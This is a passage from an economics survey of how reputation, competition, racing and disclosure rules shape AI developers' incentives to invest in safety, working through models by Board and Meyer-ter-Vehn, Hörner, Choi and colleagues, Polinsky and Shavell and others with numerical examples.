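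The collapse in Mailath and Samuelson's model depends on particular assumptions, but part of the result holds much more widely. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, consider a long-lived firm that serves a series of customers, each of whom buys once. The firm may be a committed one that always takes care, whatever the cost, or a self-interested one that takes care only when it pays. Customers see an imperfect signal of its behaviour, and any signal can follow either careful or careless work. The paper proves that if the firm is self-interested, customers almost surely find out eventually.

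The reasoning is easiest to follow when behaviour depends only on current reputation. Suppose customers expected the self-interested firm to take care this year without fail, just as the committed firm would. An incident would then reveal nothing about which kind of firm it was, so customers would not change their opinion after one. But then the firm could skip the care and lose nothing. It must therefore skip care some of the time, and customers keep learning from every incident. Cripps and colleagues show that late in the relationship a single small lapse does the firm virtually no harm, because by then one more signal barely changes customers' opinion. But the lapses add up, and customers eventually learn from the record that the firm is self-interested.

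This depends on imperfect monitoring. If customers could see every choice, the first skipped test would reveal that the firm cuts corners, and fear of being exposed could keep it careful permanently.

A firm may keep taking care even after customers know its motives. In Cripps and colleagues' example, the firm earns 2 in a period when it takes care and customers trust it, 3 when it cheats customers who trust it, and 1 when it takes no care and they do not trust it. The probability of an incident is 0.1 with care and 0.5 without. A patient firm whose motives everyone knows can then earn up to 1.75 on average. The average falls short of 2 because customers buy less eagerly after an incident, even when the firm took care and was unlucky. Klein and Leffler's premium relies on the same kind of threat. A very patient firm whose motives are still in doubt can count on nearly 2, which is up to 0.25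 a period more than the best it can earn once they are known, but this advantage is temporary. After the doubt has gone, the outcome with no care, no trust and an average of 1 is also possible.

The theorem describes the long run but does not specify how long that takes. A developer with five years of releases may still be far from the point where one signal no longer matters. Cripps and colleagues conclude, as in the earlier models, that a lasting reputation needs some mechanism that continually renews customers' uncertainty about the firm.

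*Quality at Stale Prices* (Lukyanov, Shamruk and Logina, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. One part of the firm controls quality, while a separate pricing desk can revise the price only at random moments. A high price set earlier can keep the firm supplying quality even after its reputation has fallen so far that the desk would lower the price if it could. Eventually customers learn the firm's type, and the self-interested firm stops supplying quality. The incentive to supply quality can also have little effect. If the cost of quality is just below the highest level at which the firm would ever supply it, the expected number of times the firm does so over its life is tiny. Shrinking the gap between the cost and that level to a quarter of its size cuts the expected number to about an eighth.

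### Good news and bad news

In *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013), customers try to learn whether a firm's current product is good, which the firm's past investment determines. In earlier models, they try to learn something about the firm that it did not choose, such as its talent or type.

The product is either high quality, worth 1 a year to customers, or low quality, worth 0. Customers pay a price equal to the firm's reputation *x*, defined here as the probability they assign to the product being high quality. Quality stays the same until a renewal, a random event that makes the old quality obsolete. Renewals occur at an average rate of *λ* a year. After a renewal, quality is high if the firm was investing fully at that moment and low if it was not investing. For an AI developer, a renewal might be a new generation of models or a new kind of attack that defeats the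 old safeguards.

Let *V*_H(*x*) be the value of a firm with reputation *x* and a high-quality product, *V*_L(*x*) the value with a low-quality one, and Δ(*x*) the difference between them. Full investment costs *c* a year. Over a short time d*t* it costs *c* d*t*, and it matters only if a renewal arrives in that time, which happens with probability *λ* d*t*. The firm then gains Δ(*x*). So it invests when

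*λ*Δ(*x*) > *c*.

The quality of the firm's current product does not affect its decision to invest, because a renewal replaces that quality. High quality also does not raise current revenue, since customers pay according to the quality they believe the product has. It raises revenue in later years by producing good news or preventing bad news. Whether the firm invests less as its reputation improves therefore depends on how the value of that effect changes with reputation. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found opposite answers for two ways customers learn about quality.

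Under good-news learning, customers learn from breakthroughs that only a high-quality product can produce, such as a drug's success in a trial. A breakthrough lifts the firm's reputation to 1. That jump is worth a lot to a firm with a reputation of 0.2 and almost nothing to one at 0.98, so Δ(*x*) falls as reputation rises. Firms therefore invest when their reputation is below some cutoff and shirk (don't invest) once they are trusted.

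Reputations then move in a cycle. In one case that Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn plot, the cutoff is 0.5, and a high-quality product produces breakthroughs at the same average rate as renewals arrive. A firm that has just had a breakthrough stops investing, and its reputation falls gradually because customers know it has stopped. If the average rate is once a year, its reputation reaches 0.5 after between six and seven months without another breakthrough. The firm then invests at three-quarters of the full rate, which is just enough to keep its reputation at 0.5 until the next breakthrough.

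Bad-news learning reverses the order. Only a low-quality product can suffer a breakdown, so a single breakdown takes the firm's reputation to zero. A firm at 0.98 loses nearly everything, while a firm at 0.05 had little to lose. Δ(*x*) therefore rises with reputation, so trusted firms invest and distrusted ones shirk. Over time, reputations diverge to 0 or 1. A firm that suffers a breakdown can stay at zero for good, because customers expect it not to invest and that leaves it no reason to do so. The reputation above which a firm invests can lie anywhere within a range, depending on what customers expect, so two identical firms with identical records can behave differently.

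*Reputational Incentives and Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009), an April 2009 draft of the paper, says in its abstract that incentives rise with reputation under good news and fall under bad news. That contradicts the equilibria listed in the same abstract, in which firms with low reputations invest under good news. The published paper correctly says that incentives fall with reputation under good news and rise under bad news.

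These results assume that a single event reveals whether the product is good. When news only changes the probability that it is good, the result for the most trusted firms changes. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show for a class of such cases that, if investment is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which firms with low and middling reputations invest and the most trusted firms do not. In one numerical example, the cutoff is a reputation of 0.90. The difference arises from customers' expectation that a firm will invest. That expectation keeps a highly trusted firm's reputation near 1, where news has little effect on it, so the firm may as well save the money. It raises a low reputation to the middle, where news has a large effect, so the firm invests now to have a good product when it gets there.

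The opening example is one of the imperfect cases, because careful developers have incidents too. If incidents are the only news customers receive, and a lack of incidents does too little to restore trust in a firm they expect to shirk, investment can fall into three zones. A firm invests little while it is very trusted, invests heavily after one or two incidents because another could destroy its reputation, and stops investing after several.

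Incentives to invest are more robust in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model than in Mailath and Samuelson's because quality persists. A good product keeps producing good news whatever customers expect the firm to do next, so less trusted firms can still have reason to invest even if the most trusted ones slack off. When quality goes out of date very quickly, investment disappears if customers learn through conclusive good news, but trusted firms can still be willing to invest if customers learn through conclusive bad news. AI developers replace their models often, so how their customers learn may matter more than it would for a maker of bridges.

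### Which kind of news do customers get about AI safety?

Safety rarely produces breakthroughs that customers can see. Nobody outside the company would notice a model declining to help plan an attack, but if the model does help, the story can make the front page. If customers learn about safety mainly through accidents, AI safety resembles the bad-news case. The most trusted developers would then have the most to lose and would keep investing, contrary to the hypothesis that trusted firms cut safety.

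This is an inference. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn wrote about firms in general, with examples such as exploding computer batteries and doctors facing malpractice suits, and the inference fails if accidents are too rare or if nobody traces them to the firm. Their formula for a fully trusted firm shows how much this matters. If a careless product suffers traced breakdowns at an average rate of *μ* a year and the interest rate is *r*, the firm invests when

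*λμ*(1 − *c*) / (*r*(*r* + *λ* + *μ*)) > *c*.

The table uses an interest rate of 10 per cent and an average of one renewal a year. Customers pay a fully trusted firm 1 a year, so *c* is also the share of its revenue that it spends on care.

| How often a careless product suffers a breakdown that customers trace to the firm | Highest share of revenue that a fully trusted firm will spend on care |
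|---|---|
| Once a year | 83% |
| Once in 2 years | 76% |
| Once in 20 years | 30% |
| Once in 200 years | 4% |

Spending up to 91 per cent would be worthwhile for customers and firm together. Only accidents traced to the firm deter carelessness, so the deterrent is weaker than it first appears. A firm for which care costs a tenth of revenue keeps investing as long as carelessness would produce a traced accident at least about once in eighty years. But if carelessness causes an accident every twenty years and outsiders connect one in ten of them with the firm, a traced accident happens only once in 200 years, and the last row of the table applies. Outsiders could easily miss the connection when a criminal uses several companies' models, or when the harm emerges long after the conversation that contributed to it.

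The table also assumes that one breakdown proves carelessness and that trust never returns, and both are doubtful for AI. In the opening example, an incident was five times as likely at a careless developer as at a careful one, and a reputation of 0.99 fell only slightly after it. To bring that reputation down to one half, an incident would have to be 99 times as likely at a careless developer. An accident alone will rarely be such strong evidence. But an investigation might find that the developer had skipped the test that would have caught the fault, which a careful developer would almost never do. Investigations may therefore do more than the accidents themselves to keep trusted developers in the bad-news case, but they require someone with access to the company's records.

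Customers might also take other kinds of success as evidence of safety. A developer whose models keep winning coding contests may seem good at everything, including testing. Its reputation for safety would then rise for reasons that have little to do with safety, and it could neglect testing and still win as many contests.

Even a firm with a valuable reputation may protect it by hiding problems instead of taking care. In *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, Halac and Kremer study a manager who learns privately whether a project is failing and whose reputation would suffer if he admitted it. He may continue a failing project for that reason, as when a banker rolls over bad loans. When managers learn from bad news, such as a default, this distortion tends to grow with the project's expected quality. The results differ when they learn from good news. A highly regarded AI developer that discovers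 a fault in a model already on sale might similarly be tempted to leave it running, because withdrawing it would reveal the fault.

Wolitzky describes a more extreme case, from a 2003 paper by Ely and Välimäki. A car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic knows which. Dishonest mechanics always replace the engine. An honest mechanic who happens to have replaced many engines in a row begins to look dishonest, and could clear his name by giving the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine. Motorists foresee this and avoid mechanics with such a record. A mechanic one engine short of that record then has the same reason to give the wrong repair, so motorists avoid him too, and the reasoning repeats back to the first customer. If the mechanic cares enough about the future, the model has equilibria in which nobody ever hires him, even though he is honest and motorists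 are almost certain of it. Concern for reputation can therefore lead a firm to do what looks careful instead of what its customers need.

### Firms that can leave the market

*A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, first circulated in 2010 and published in 2022) extends the good-news case by letting a struggling firm close down, which none of the models above allows. The firm pays a running cost as well as the cost of investment, and it can leave at any time.

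A firm will put up with losses for a while in the hope of a breakthrough that restores trust. Suppose that its running cost is half of what a fully trusted firm earns, that a high-quality product has a breakthrough every two years on average, and that returning to full trust would be worth two years of a fully trusted firm's revenue. The firm loses money once its reputation falls below 0.5, but it stays in the market until its reputation falls to about 0.25.

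How much a firm invests as its reputation falls depends on whether it knows the quality of its own product. If it is as uncertain as its customers, and if renewals are infrequent and investment is cheap, it invests when its reputation is middling and stops near either extreme. Near the exit point, the firm stops investing because it expects to close soon. Customers expect it to stop, so its reputation falls faster. Near the top, if customers believed the firm was investing, they would attribute a lack of breakthroughs to bad luck, so it would have little reason to invest. This pattern depends on reputation, so it matches a firm's age only if the firm starts in the middle and rises.

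If a firm knows its own quality, its incentive to invest is strongest when its reputation is so low that it is about to leave the market, and falls steadily as its reputation rises. A failing firm that invests successfully sees at once that its product has improved, so it stays in business. A firm that doesn't know its own quality has to wait for the market to discover the improvement, and may close before then.

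For rare harms, AI developers are probably closer to the uncertain firm, since Bengio and colleagues reported that testing before release has become less reliable. If so, a developer about to run out of money would skimp on safety, and so might one that everybody trusts. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found that firms near exit also skimp when customers learn gradually from noisy reports, and that firms with the highest reputations skimp to some extent under any form of learning without conclusive bad news. A researcher who compared only the most trusted developers with the weakest ones might therefore find little difference in their safety spending, even if both spent far less than the developers in between.

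## Do rivals and new entrants keep an established developer careful?

In the models where trust makes a firm less careful, an incident that lowers its reputation from 0.99 to 0.95 hardly reduces its revenue. In Hörner's model, customers can switch firms for free, so after the same incident they all leave for a rival that is still at 0.99 and charges the same price.

In Hörner's model, many firms sell to many customers every year. Firms are competent or inept, as in Mailath and Samuelson's model, and a bad result can follow either high or low effort. Customers see their own firm's results, the prices that other firms charge and whether those firms have kept any customers. They can switch firms every year. If all surviving firms charge the same price and the competent ones always work hard, customers must all think equally well of their current firms, because any customer who expected to do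 better elsewhere would switch. Customers of a firm that has never had a bad result have the highest possible opinion of it, so a firm must lose all its customers after one bad result.

Over time, nearly all surviving firms are competent, and everybody knows it. They still work hard because the penalty for a single failure never shrinks. A monopolist with the same record could slacken because its customers would stay.

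Customers still have to pay a quality premium. In the long run it settles at

*m* = *r* × *s* × *g* / (*g* − *b*),

where *r* is the interest rate, *s* is the saving from carelessness, and *g* and *b* are the chances of a good result with and without care. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, a saving of 20, and incidents in one year out of ten for careful firms and one out of two for careless ones, the premium is 4.5. If careful work never fails and careless work fails one time in twenty, it is 40, which is exactly what the earlier premium condition gave for a firm that buyers catch one time in twenty. So rivals do not make honesty any cheaper. They explain why customers would carry out the threat to leave.

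New entrants also help keep an established firm careful. In a version of the model where firms keep entering, new firms sell at a loss at first, as in Shapiro's model, and raise their prices as their records lengthen. An old firm therefore always competes with younger firms that are less trusted but cheaper. Hörner argues that these younger firms could be enough on their own to keep the old one careful. However, an unlucky incident drives out even a careful firm, so a careful firm with a one-in-ten chance of an incident each year lasts ten years on average.

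AI developers fit this picture only in part. Hörner points out that the result breaks down if switching costs anything, because a firm's reputation eventually gets so close to 1 that a failure barely moves it. In the example above, a customer who stays with the firm at 0.95 instead of moving to one at 0.99 is about 1.5 percentage points less likely to have a year without incidents. A business that has built its software around one developer's model would not rebuild it for that. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, expect switching costs to grow as AI agents learn their users' habits and preferences, because users would lose the benefit of that learning by moving. Firms can also keep disappointed customers by cutting prices. Hörner found that reputations are then harder to sustain, and survive only if care costs very little.

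Customers must also notice the failure, and few do when the harm is rare. They then need a better firm to switch to. If competing developers build similar systems from similar data, an incident at one suggests that the others have the same fault, so customers gain little by leaving.

### Newcomers with less to lose

In Hörner's model, newcomers keep an old firm careful by offering its customers an alternative. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes newcomers who compete by being less careful.

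In their model, an established company and a newcomer each train an AI model on their own data. Each chooses what share of its training examples to label with the best-performing answer and what share with the safest. The two answers differ, so extra safety lowers performance somewhat. A company suffers reputational damage if its model strays too far from the safe answers, and the limit is tighter for the established company. Jagadeesan and colleagues justify this by noting that a company with many users attracts more attention from the public and regulators, whose rules often apply only to models trained with large resources.

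This is the opposite of the hypothesis that trusted firms cut safety, but it is an assumption of the model, not a result. The model also gives neither company a reason to be safer than its limit requires. The assumption has some merit, since more attention raises the chance that somebody discovers a cut, and a market leader has more customers to lose. But a long good record makes each customer slower to leave, and the net effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured for AI developers.

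Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that caution reduces an established company's lead. Even if the established company has unlimited data, a newcomer with looser safety limits can outperform it with a finite amount. When both have limited data, the amount the newcomer needs grows more slowly than the amount the established company has. In settings that resemble language models, there is a range where a sixteenfold increase in the established company's data raises the newcomer's requirement only eightfold. Beyond that range, the newcomer's requirement stops growing.

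The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two limits converge. In the same settings, halving the gap between them raises the newcomer's data requirement about eightfold, or about fifteenfold when the gap is already small. A regulator who held newcomers to the established company's standard would therefore make the market safer but harder to enter. The model covers only a single contest, so it does not show what happens after a newcomer succeeds and attracts the same scrutiny.

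### Business customers who pay for safety

Business customers such as the travel agencies in Tsoy's model give a developer a reason to invest in safety, because they will pay more for a model that causes them fewer accidents. They also invest heavily themselves, since an agency with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. If five agencies offer moderately similar services and accidents fall in proportion to the safety data accumulated, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about one and a half times as much data as would maximise the industry's profit. But rivalry also shrinks the profits that pay for the data. Under the same assumptions, each of ten agencies aims for about a third less data than each of two.

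The developer, by contrast, pays for its safety training before it bargains over fees with each agency separately, so it collects only part of the gain. Suppose that the agencies pay flat subscription fees, that the developer has half the bargaining power, and that the usefulness of its general-purpose safety data to an agency is proportional to the square root of the amount. As long as the agencies also do some safety training themselves, the developer then buys a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but they can't do so through separate fee negotiations.

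In Tsoy's main model, a developer with many business customers invests more, since one round of training serves them all. In a large enough industry, the agencies leave the work entirely to the developer. This suggests that a developer's safety spending could grow with its success. However, the model has only one developer, so an agency cannot threaten to move to a competitor. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

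### Racing to release first

Rivals can also make a developer less careful, because a developer that releases late can lose market share. Choi and colleagues study two developers, each with a system that may be unsafe. Each can release immediately or test for one period first. A safe system earns 1 per period for a sole seller. An unsafe system causes an accident, and the seller loses *L* and withdraws it. Testing never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. If only one firm releases in the first period and its system turns out to be safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

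Suppose each system has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe, an accident costs 4.5, and tests catch every unsafe system. A sole seller that releases without a test earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1 in the first period, so the firms would do best to agree to wait. If the second period matters as much as the first and the correlation between the two systems' risks is 0.5, each firm earns 0.44 when both wait and 0.39 when both release early. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market an early release secures.

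| Share the early firm keeps | Profit from releasing alone | Profit from waiting while the rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.52 | 0.26 | Both release early |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.37 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 55% | 0.38 | 0.40 | Both wait |

With a share of 75 per cent, each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had waited. With a share of 60 per cent, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to. When both release early, they split the customers and the expected cost of accidents, so a rival's early release makes a firm's own less risky. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to fear of missing out.

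A race is more likely when the firms' systems resemble each other. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so each firm expects to face a competitor later and values a head start more.

Similar systems can also lead both firms to wait too long. If the systems carry identical risks, a firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching its rival's release, which is tempting when tests are unreliable. Suppose that tests miss a quarter of unsafe systems, the firm that releases early keeps 60 per cent of the market, and the chance that a system is unsafe is 22 per cent. One firm then releases while the other watches. If the chance that a system is unsafe is 25 per cent, neither releases, although their combined profit would be higher if both did. The delay may still be good for the public, because Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do very large harm to society, it is usually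 best for nobody to release early.

A developer without rivals might not wait long enough. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist's timing is right for society only if its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If an accident does harm worth 100 and consumers gain as much as the firm does, *C* is 1 and the firm must be liable for 50. If it is liable for less, it takes risks that society would not.

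The model covers skipped testing but not cuts to safety research, because each system is already safe or unsafe before the firms decide anything. It also treats *L* as fixed, although part of what a developer loses in an accident is trust, and that loss varies between developers.

### More developers and a shared catastrophe

Accidents in that model hurt the firm that caused them, but a catastrophe might hurt every developer at once, which changes how rivalry affects safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but takes longer. As the number of firms grows, each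 devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Once there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that dropped out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well race and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources can lower the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because some of the extra goes to safety, but it raises the risk when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous and a crowded one less so.

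*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically. Three developers work through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each wants to finish first, and each counts the damage a catastrophe would do to itself but not to the others. When they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule limiting the share of computing power spent on capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent.

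These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the developers' eagerness to win so that they would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a pace, not that developers are racing. When Gan assumes a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no degree of eagerness produces that split.

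In Gan's model, every developer devotes a constant 5 per cent of its computing power to safety, whether or not it is racing. A race is still more dangerous because capabilities advance before safety knowledge has had time to accumulate. Raising every developer's safety share to 25 per cent without slowing the race lowers the risk only from 75 to about 54 per cent. Anyone who measured safety investment by budgets alone would therefore miss the cut that racing developers make in the time spent on safety.

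Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one careful firm can achieve. In their model, when one firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all developers.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when firms release. Suppose that being first is worth 100 and that the first release, whoever makes it, carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost every firm 1,000. A firm that goes first expects 100 − 100 = 0, and one that goes second expects 0 − 100 = −100. Going first is better by 100, and the difference would be the same if the disaster were ten times as costly. If so, even a frightening near miss would not lead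 firms to delay their releases.

The expected loss drops out of a firm's decision only if the danger is the same whichever firm goes first, and whenever it does so. If a firm's own delay makes the outcome safer, as in Gan's model, the expected loss does affect its decision. Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Whether alarming evidence would slow developers therefore depends largely on whether each believes its own caution changes the danger.

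### Telling a race from a secure reputation

A developer might spend less on safety because its customers already trust it, or because it fears that a rival will get ahead. These two causes would produce different patterns.

| | If the cause is a secure reputation | If the cause is a race |
|---|---|---|
| Who cuts | Developers with long, good records | Developers in close competition, trusted or not |
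| When | Gradually, as years pass without incidents | When a rival catches up or is about to release |
| After a developer's own public failure | It takes more care, because customers doubt it again | It changes little unless its rivals slow down too |
| When a capable new rival appears | Care increases, if customers can switch easily | Care decreases |
| What would restore care | Audits and investigations that can revive doubt | A limit that binds all the competitors |

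The predictions about a failure and a new rival are the most useful, because the two explanations predict opposite outcomes in those cases. The prediction about timing is the least useful, because AI developers built their reputations in the same years that competition intensified, so a gradual decline at one developer would fit both explanations. A fairer test would compare an established developer with a newcomer of similar capability over the same months. If both cut safety spending by a similar proportion, trust is unlikely to be the reason. Comparing only their spending levels would mislead, because newcomers may spend less from the start, as Jagadeesan and colleagues assume.

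Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A developer that was only relying on its good reputation would not have this reason to support rules, so its support is some evidence that it is not doing that. The evidence is weak, though, because supporting rules is also good publicity.

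A race and a secure reputation can both make a firm less careful at the same time, and each can strengthen the other's effect. A race raises the premium needed to keep a firm careful, and a secure reputation makes an early release more attractive by reducing the cost of an accident. In the two-firm example, both developers wait if an early release secures 55 per cent of the market and an accident costs 4.5. If customers' trust lowered that cost to 4.1 for both firms, each would release early whatever the other did.

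## Does compulsory disclosure of test results strengthen the incentive to invest?

A trusted developer can release a model early partly because customers cannot see which tests it skipped. A law could require developers to publish their test results. According to the unraveling argument, such a law is unnecessary, because buyers assume that a developer that does not publish its results has bad ones.

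### Why silence should give a firm away

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces the argument to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. In this argument, a firm can stay silent or tell only part of the truth, but it cannot publish anything false, and buyers know that it will choose whatever suits it best.

Golding (1982) goes through the steps in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a paper written at the US Federal Trade Commission. Suppose firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If no firm publishes its score, buyers pay every firm the price for a score of 50, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. The firms that remain silent average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and the average falls to 12.5. This continues until only the worst firm, which gains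 nothing by publishing, is left. No other outcome lasts, because the best firm in any larger silent group scores above the group's average and so gains by publishing.

If this were true of AI developers, a disclosure law would change nothing, because customers would already assume the worst about any untested model, however good the developer's record.

### Why firms stay silent anyway

Unraveling requires that publishing costs nothing, that every buyer treats silence as bad news, and that every firm knows its own score. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work on what happens when each of these conditions fails. (Their own paper studies a different obstacle, which arises when the listener sets the terms of the deal. For example, a buyer who proves how much she wants something may simply face a higher price.)

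Suppose that publishing costs a firm as much as 10 points of its score would earn. A firm with a score of 20 would be left with the value of 10 points if it published. The silent firms below it also average 10, so it has no reason to publish. For an AI developer, the costs include staff time, outside verification and any help that a detailed report gives to attackers or competitors.

Some buyers may not think about why a firm is silent. If one buyer in four assumes that a silent firm is average, and the price reflects the average opinion, firms with scores below 20 again hide them.

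Firms that have not tested cause more trouble. Golding found that if a share *p* of firms have no result and cannot prove it, the others hide every score below

100 × √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

| What stops full disclosure | Size of the obstacle | Scores that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is costly | 5 points | Below 10 |
| | 10 points | Below 20 |
| Some buyers think a silent firm is average | 1 in 10 | Below 9 |
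| | 1 in 4 | Below 20 |
| Some firms have no result | 1 in 100 | Below 9 |
| | 1 in 10 | Below 24 |
| | 1 in 4 | Below 33 |

Even if only one firm in a hundred has no result, the others can hide about the worst 9% of their results. An AI developer can claim that it never ran a particular test, or that the test was inconclusive, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this.

Golding also considered whether a firm could earn a reputation for publishing everything, including its bad results. When such a firm had no result to report, customers would pay it more, because they would believe it wasn't hiding a bad one. But that trust also makes lying profitable. If the firm has recently reported fewer inconclusive tests than customers expected, it can pass off a terrible result as an inconclusive one. Golding expected firms to "milk" their reputations like this from time to time. A trusted firm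 may therefore be tempted to become less candid as well as less careful. Long contracts reduce the temptation, because hiding a result earns nothing from customers who have already agreed on a price, and candour helps when they renew.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring firms to publish what they know is the obvious remedy if they hide bad results, but Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that a firm under this requirement may choose not to investigate its products' risks.

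In their model, a firm can pay to find out how much harm its product is likely to do, and buyers cannot tell whether it has. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that finds a low risk publishes the result and charges more, while a firm that finds a high risk stays silent and looks to buyers like one that never tested. Compulsory disclosure makes testing less attractive because the firm can no longer hide a bad result, and because buyers no longer suspect a firm that publishes nothing of hiding one.

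Suppose a product is worth 100 to a buyer before counting the harm it may do. The expected harm is either 10 or 50, with equal chances, and nobody knows which until the firm tests. The firm is not liable, so buyers subtract the harm they expect from the price they will pay. If the firm must disclose its test results, an untested product sells for 70 and a tested one sells for 90 or 50, which also averages 70, so the firm gains nothing by testing. If disclosure is voluntary and buyers assume that a firm that discloses nothing has found the higher harm, an untested product sells for only 50, and testing raises the average price by 20.

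Now suppose that the firm can repair a product that fails, at a cost of 15, which lowers the expected harm from 50 to 10. The repaired product sells for 90, leaving the firm 75 after paying for the repair. The firm's average payoff after testing rises to 82.5.

| Rule | Price if untested | Average return after testing | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose, no repair possible | 70 | 70 | 0 |
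| Voluntary, silence read as failure, no repair possible | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Duty to disclose, repair costs 15 | 70 | 82.5 | 12.5 |
| Voluntary, silence read as failure, repair costs 15 | 50 | 82.5 | 32.5 |

If the test itself costs 20, a firm that can repair its product tests when disclosure is voluntary but not when disclosure is compulsory.

The example assumes that a firm sells one unit at the highest price buyers will pay, that tests are always right and that publishing is free. It also assumes that buyers know the odds and can check a repair, and that the regulator can find out whether a firm holds a result. Polinsky and Shavell defend a similar assumption about the regulator because the state, unlike a private auditor, can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. The example also depends on buyers reading silence as failure, which they have reason to do only if nearly every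 firm tests. If they thought that silent firms had mostly not tested, a silent firm's product would sell for 70, and a firm that could not repair its product would gain only 10 from testing. Golding also found that the outcome depends on expectations. When testing costs a moderate amount, the market can settle with every firm testing or with none.

Although compulsory disclosure can make firms less willing to look for faults, it can also make them more willing to fix the ones they find. Suppose the repair costs 25 instead of 15, and buyers think that silent firms have mostly not tested. A firm that finds a fault could repair it and keep 65, or say nothing and collect 70, so it says nothing. Under a duty to disclose, the unrepaired product would sell for 50, so the firm repairs it.

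Whether the loss of testing matters depends on what testing is worth to society. In the example without repair, buyers would buy the product whatever the result, so a firm gains 20 by testing only because it avoids suspicion, and nobody else benefits. With repair at a cost of 15, a test saves 25 half the time, so it is worth 12.5 to society, which is exactly the firm's gain under the duty. Testing under voluntary disclosure is therefore excessive in both cases. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) likewise concludes that voluntary disclosure gives too strong an incentive to acquire information and that sellers should have to disclose.

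Polinsky and Shavell reach a less definite conclusion because the firms in their model cannot capture the full value of information to buyers. If demand is linear in price, a firm that must disclose its results gains only half the social value of testing. Voluntary disclosure gives firms an extra incentive to test, which can then correct a shortage of testing. They prove that either rule can be better for society but could not find a simple condition that determines which one is.

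### How liability changes the result

Polinsky and Shavell obtained these results for a firm that does not pay for harm. The results also hold under negligence, where a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, because in their model a firm always takes the required care and buyers still bear the harm. Their negligence rule covers how a firm makes its product, not whether it tests or discloses. If a court treated skipping a standard test as negligent, it would in effect impose a duty to test.

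Under strict liability a firm pays for all harm, however careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation, so they don't care about the risk, and compulsory disclosure makes no difference. In the constructed example, the product sells for 100 and the firm expects to pay 10 or 50 in damages. Testing and repairing saves it 12.5 on average, whether or not it publishes the result. If buyers can also reduce harm by using the product carefully, Polinsky and Shavell find that the firm wants to publish even bad results, because careful use lowers the total cost the firm bears.

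This does not hold if the firm cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the victims are not customers, and the dangerous version's expected harm of 50 is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 50,000, while the repaired version's expected harm of 10 is a one-in-five-thousand chance of the same loss. A firm with only 10,000 expects to pay 10 for the dangerous version and 2 for the repaired one. Repair would cost 15 and save it 8, so it would not repair the product and would have no use for a test.

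In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, Daughety and Reinganum (2006) also conclude that liability matters, but for a different reason. The firm in their model already knows how safe its product is, so a disclosure rule cannot discourage testing. The firm can either pay to publish proof of safety or let buyers infer safety from the price. When it faces little liability, a safer product costs more to supply, and a firm that relies on price can show that its product is safe only by charging so much that a firm with a less safe product would not copy it, which reduces sales.

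For example, suppose that each increase of 1 in the price loses one customer. The keenest buyer would pay 100 for the safe product, which costs 25 to supply, and 90 for the less safe one, which costs 20. Daughety and Reinganum's formulas give the less safe firm a profit of 1,225. If buyers could see that a product was safe, the safe firm would charge 62.50 and earn about 1,406. When they can't, it has to raise its price to about 79 to convince them, and it earns only about 1,122. That is less than the less safe firm earns, so a firm has no reason to invest in safety.

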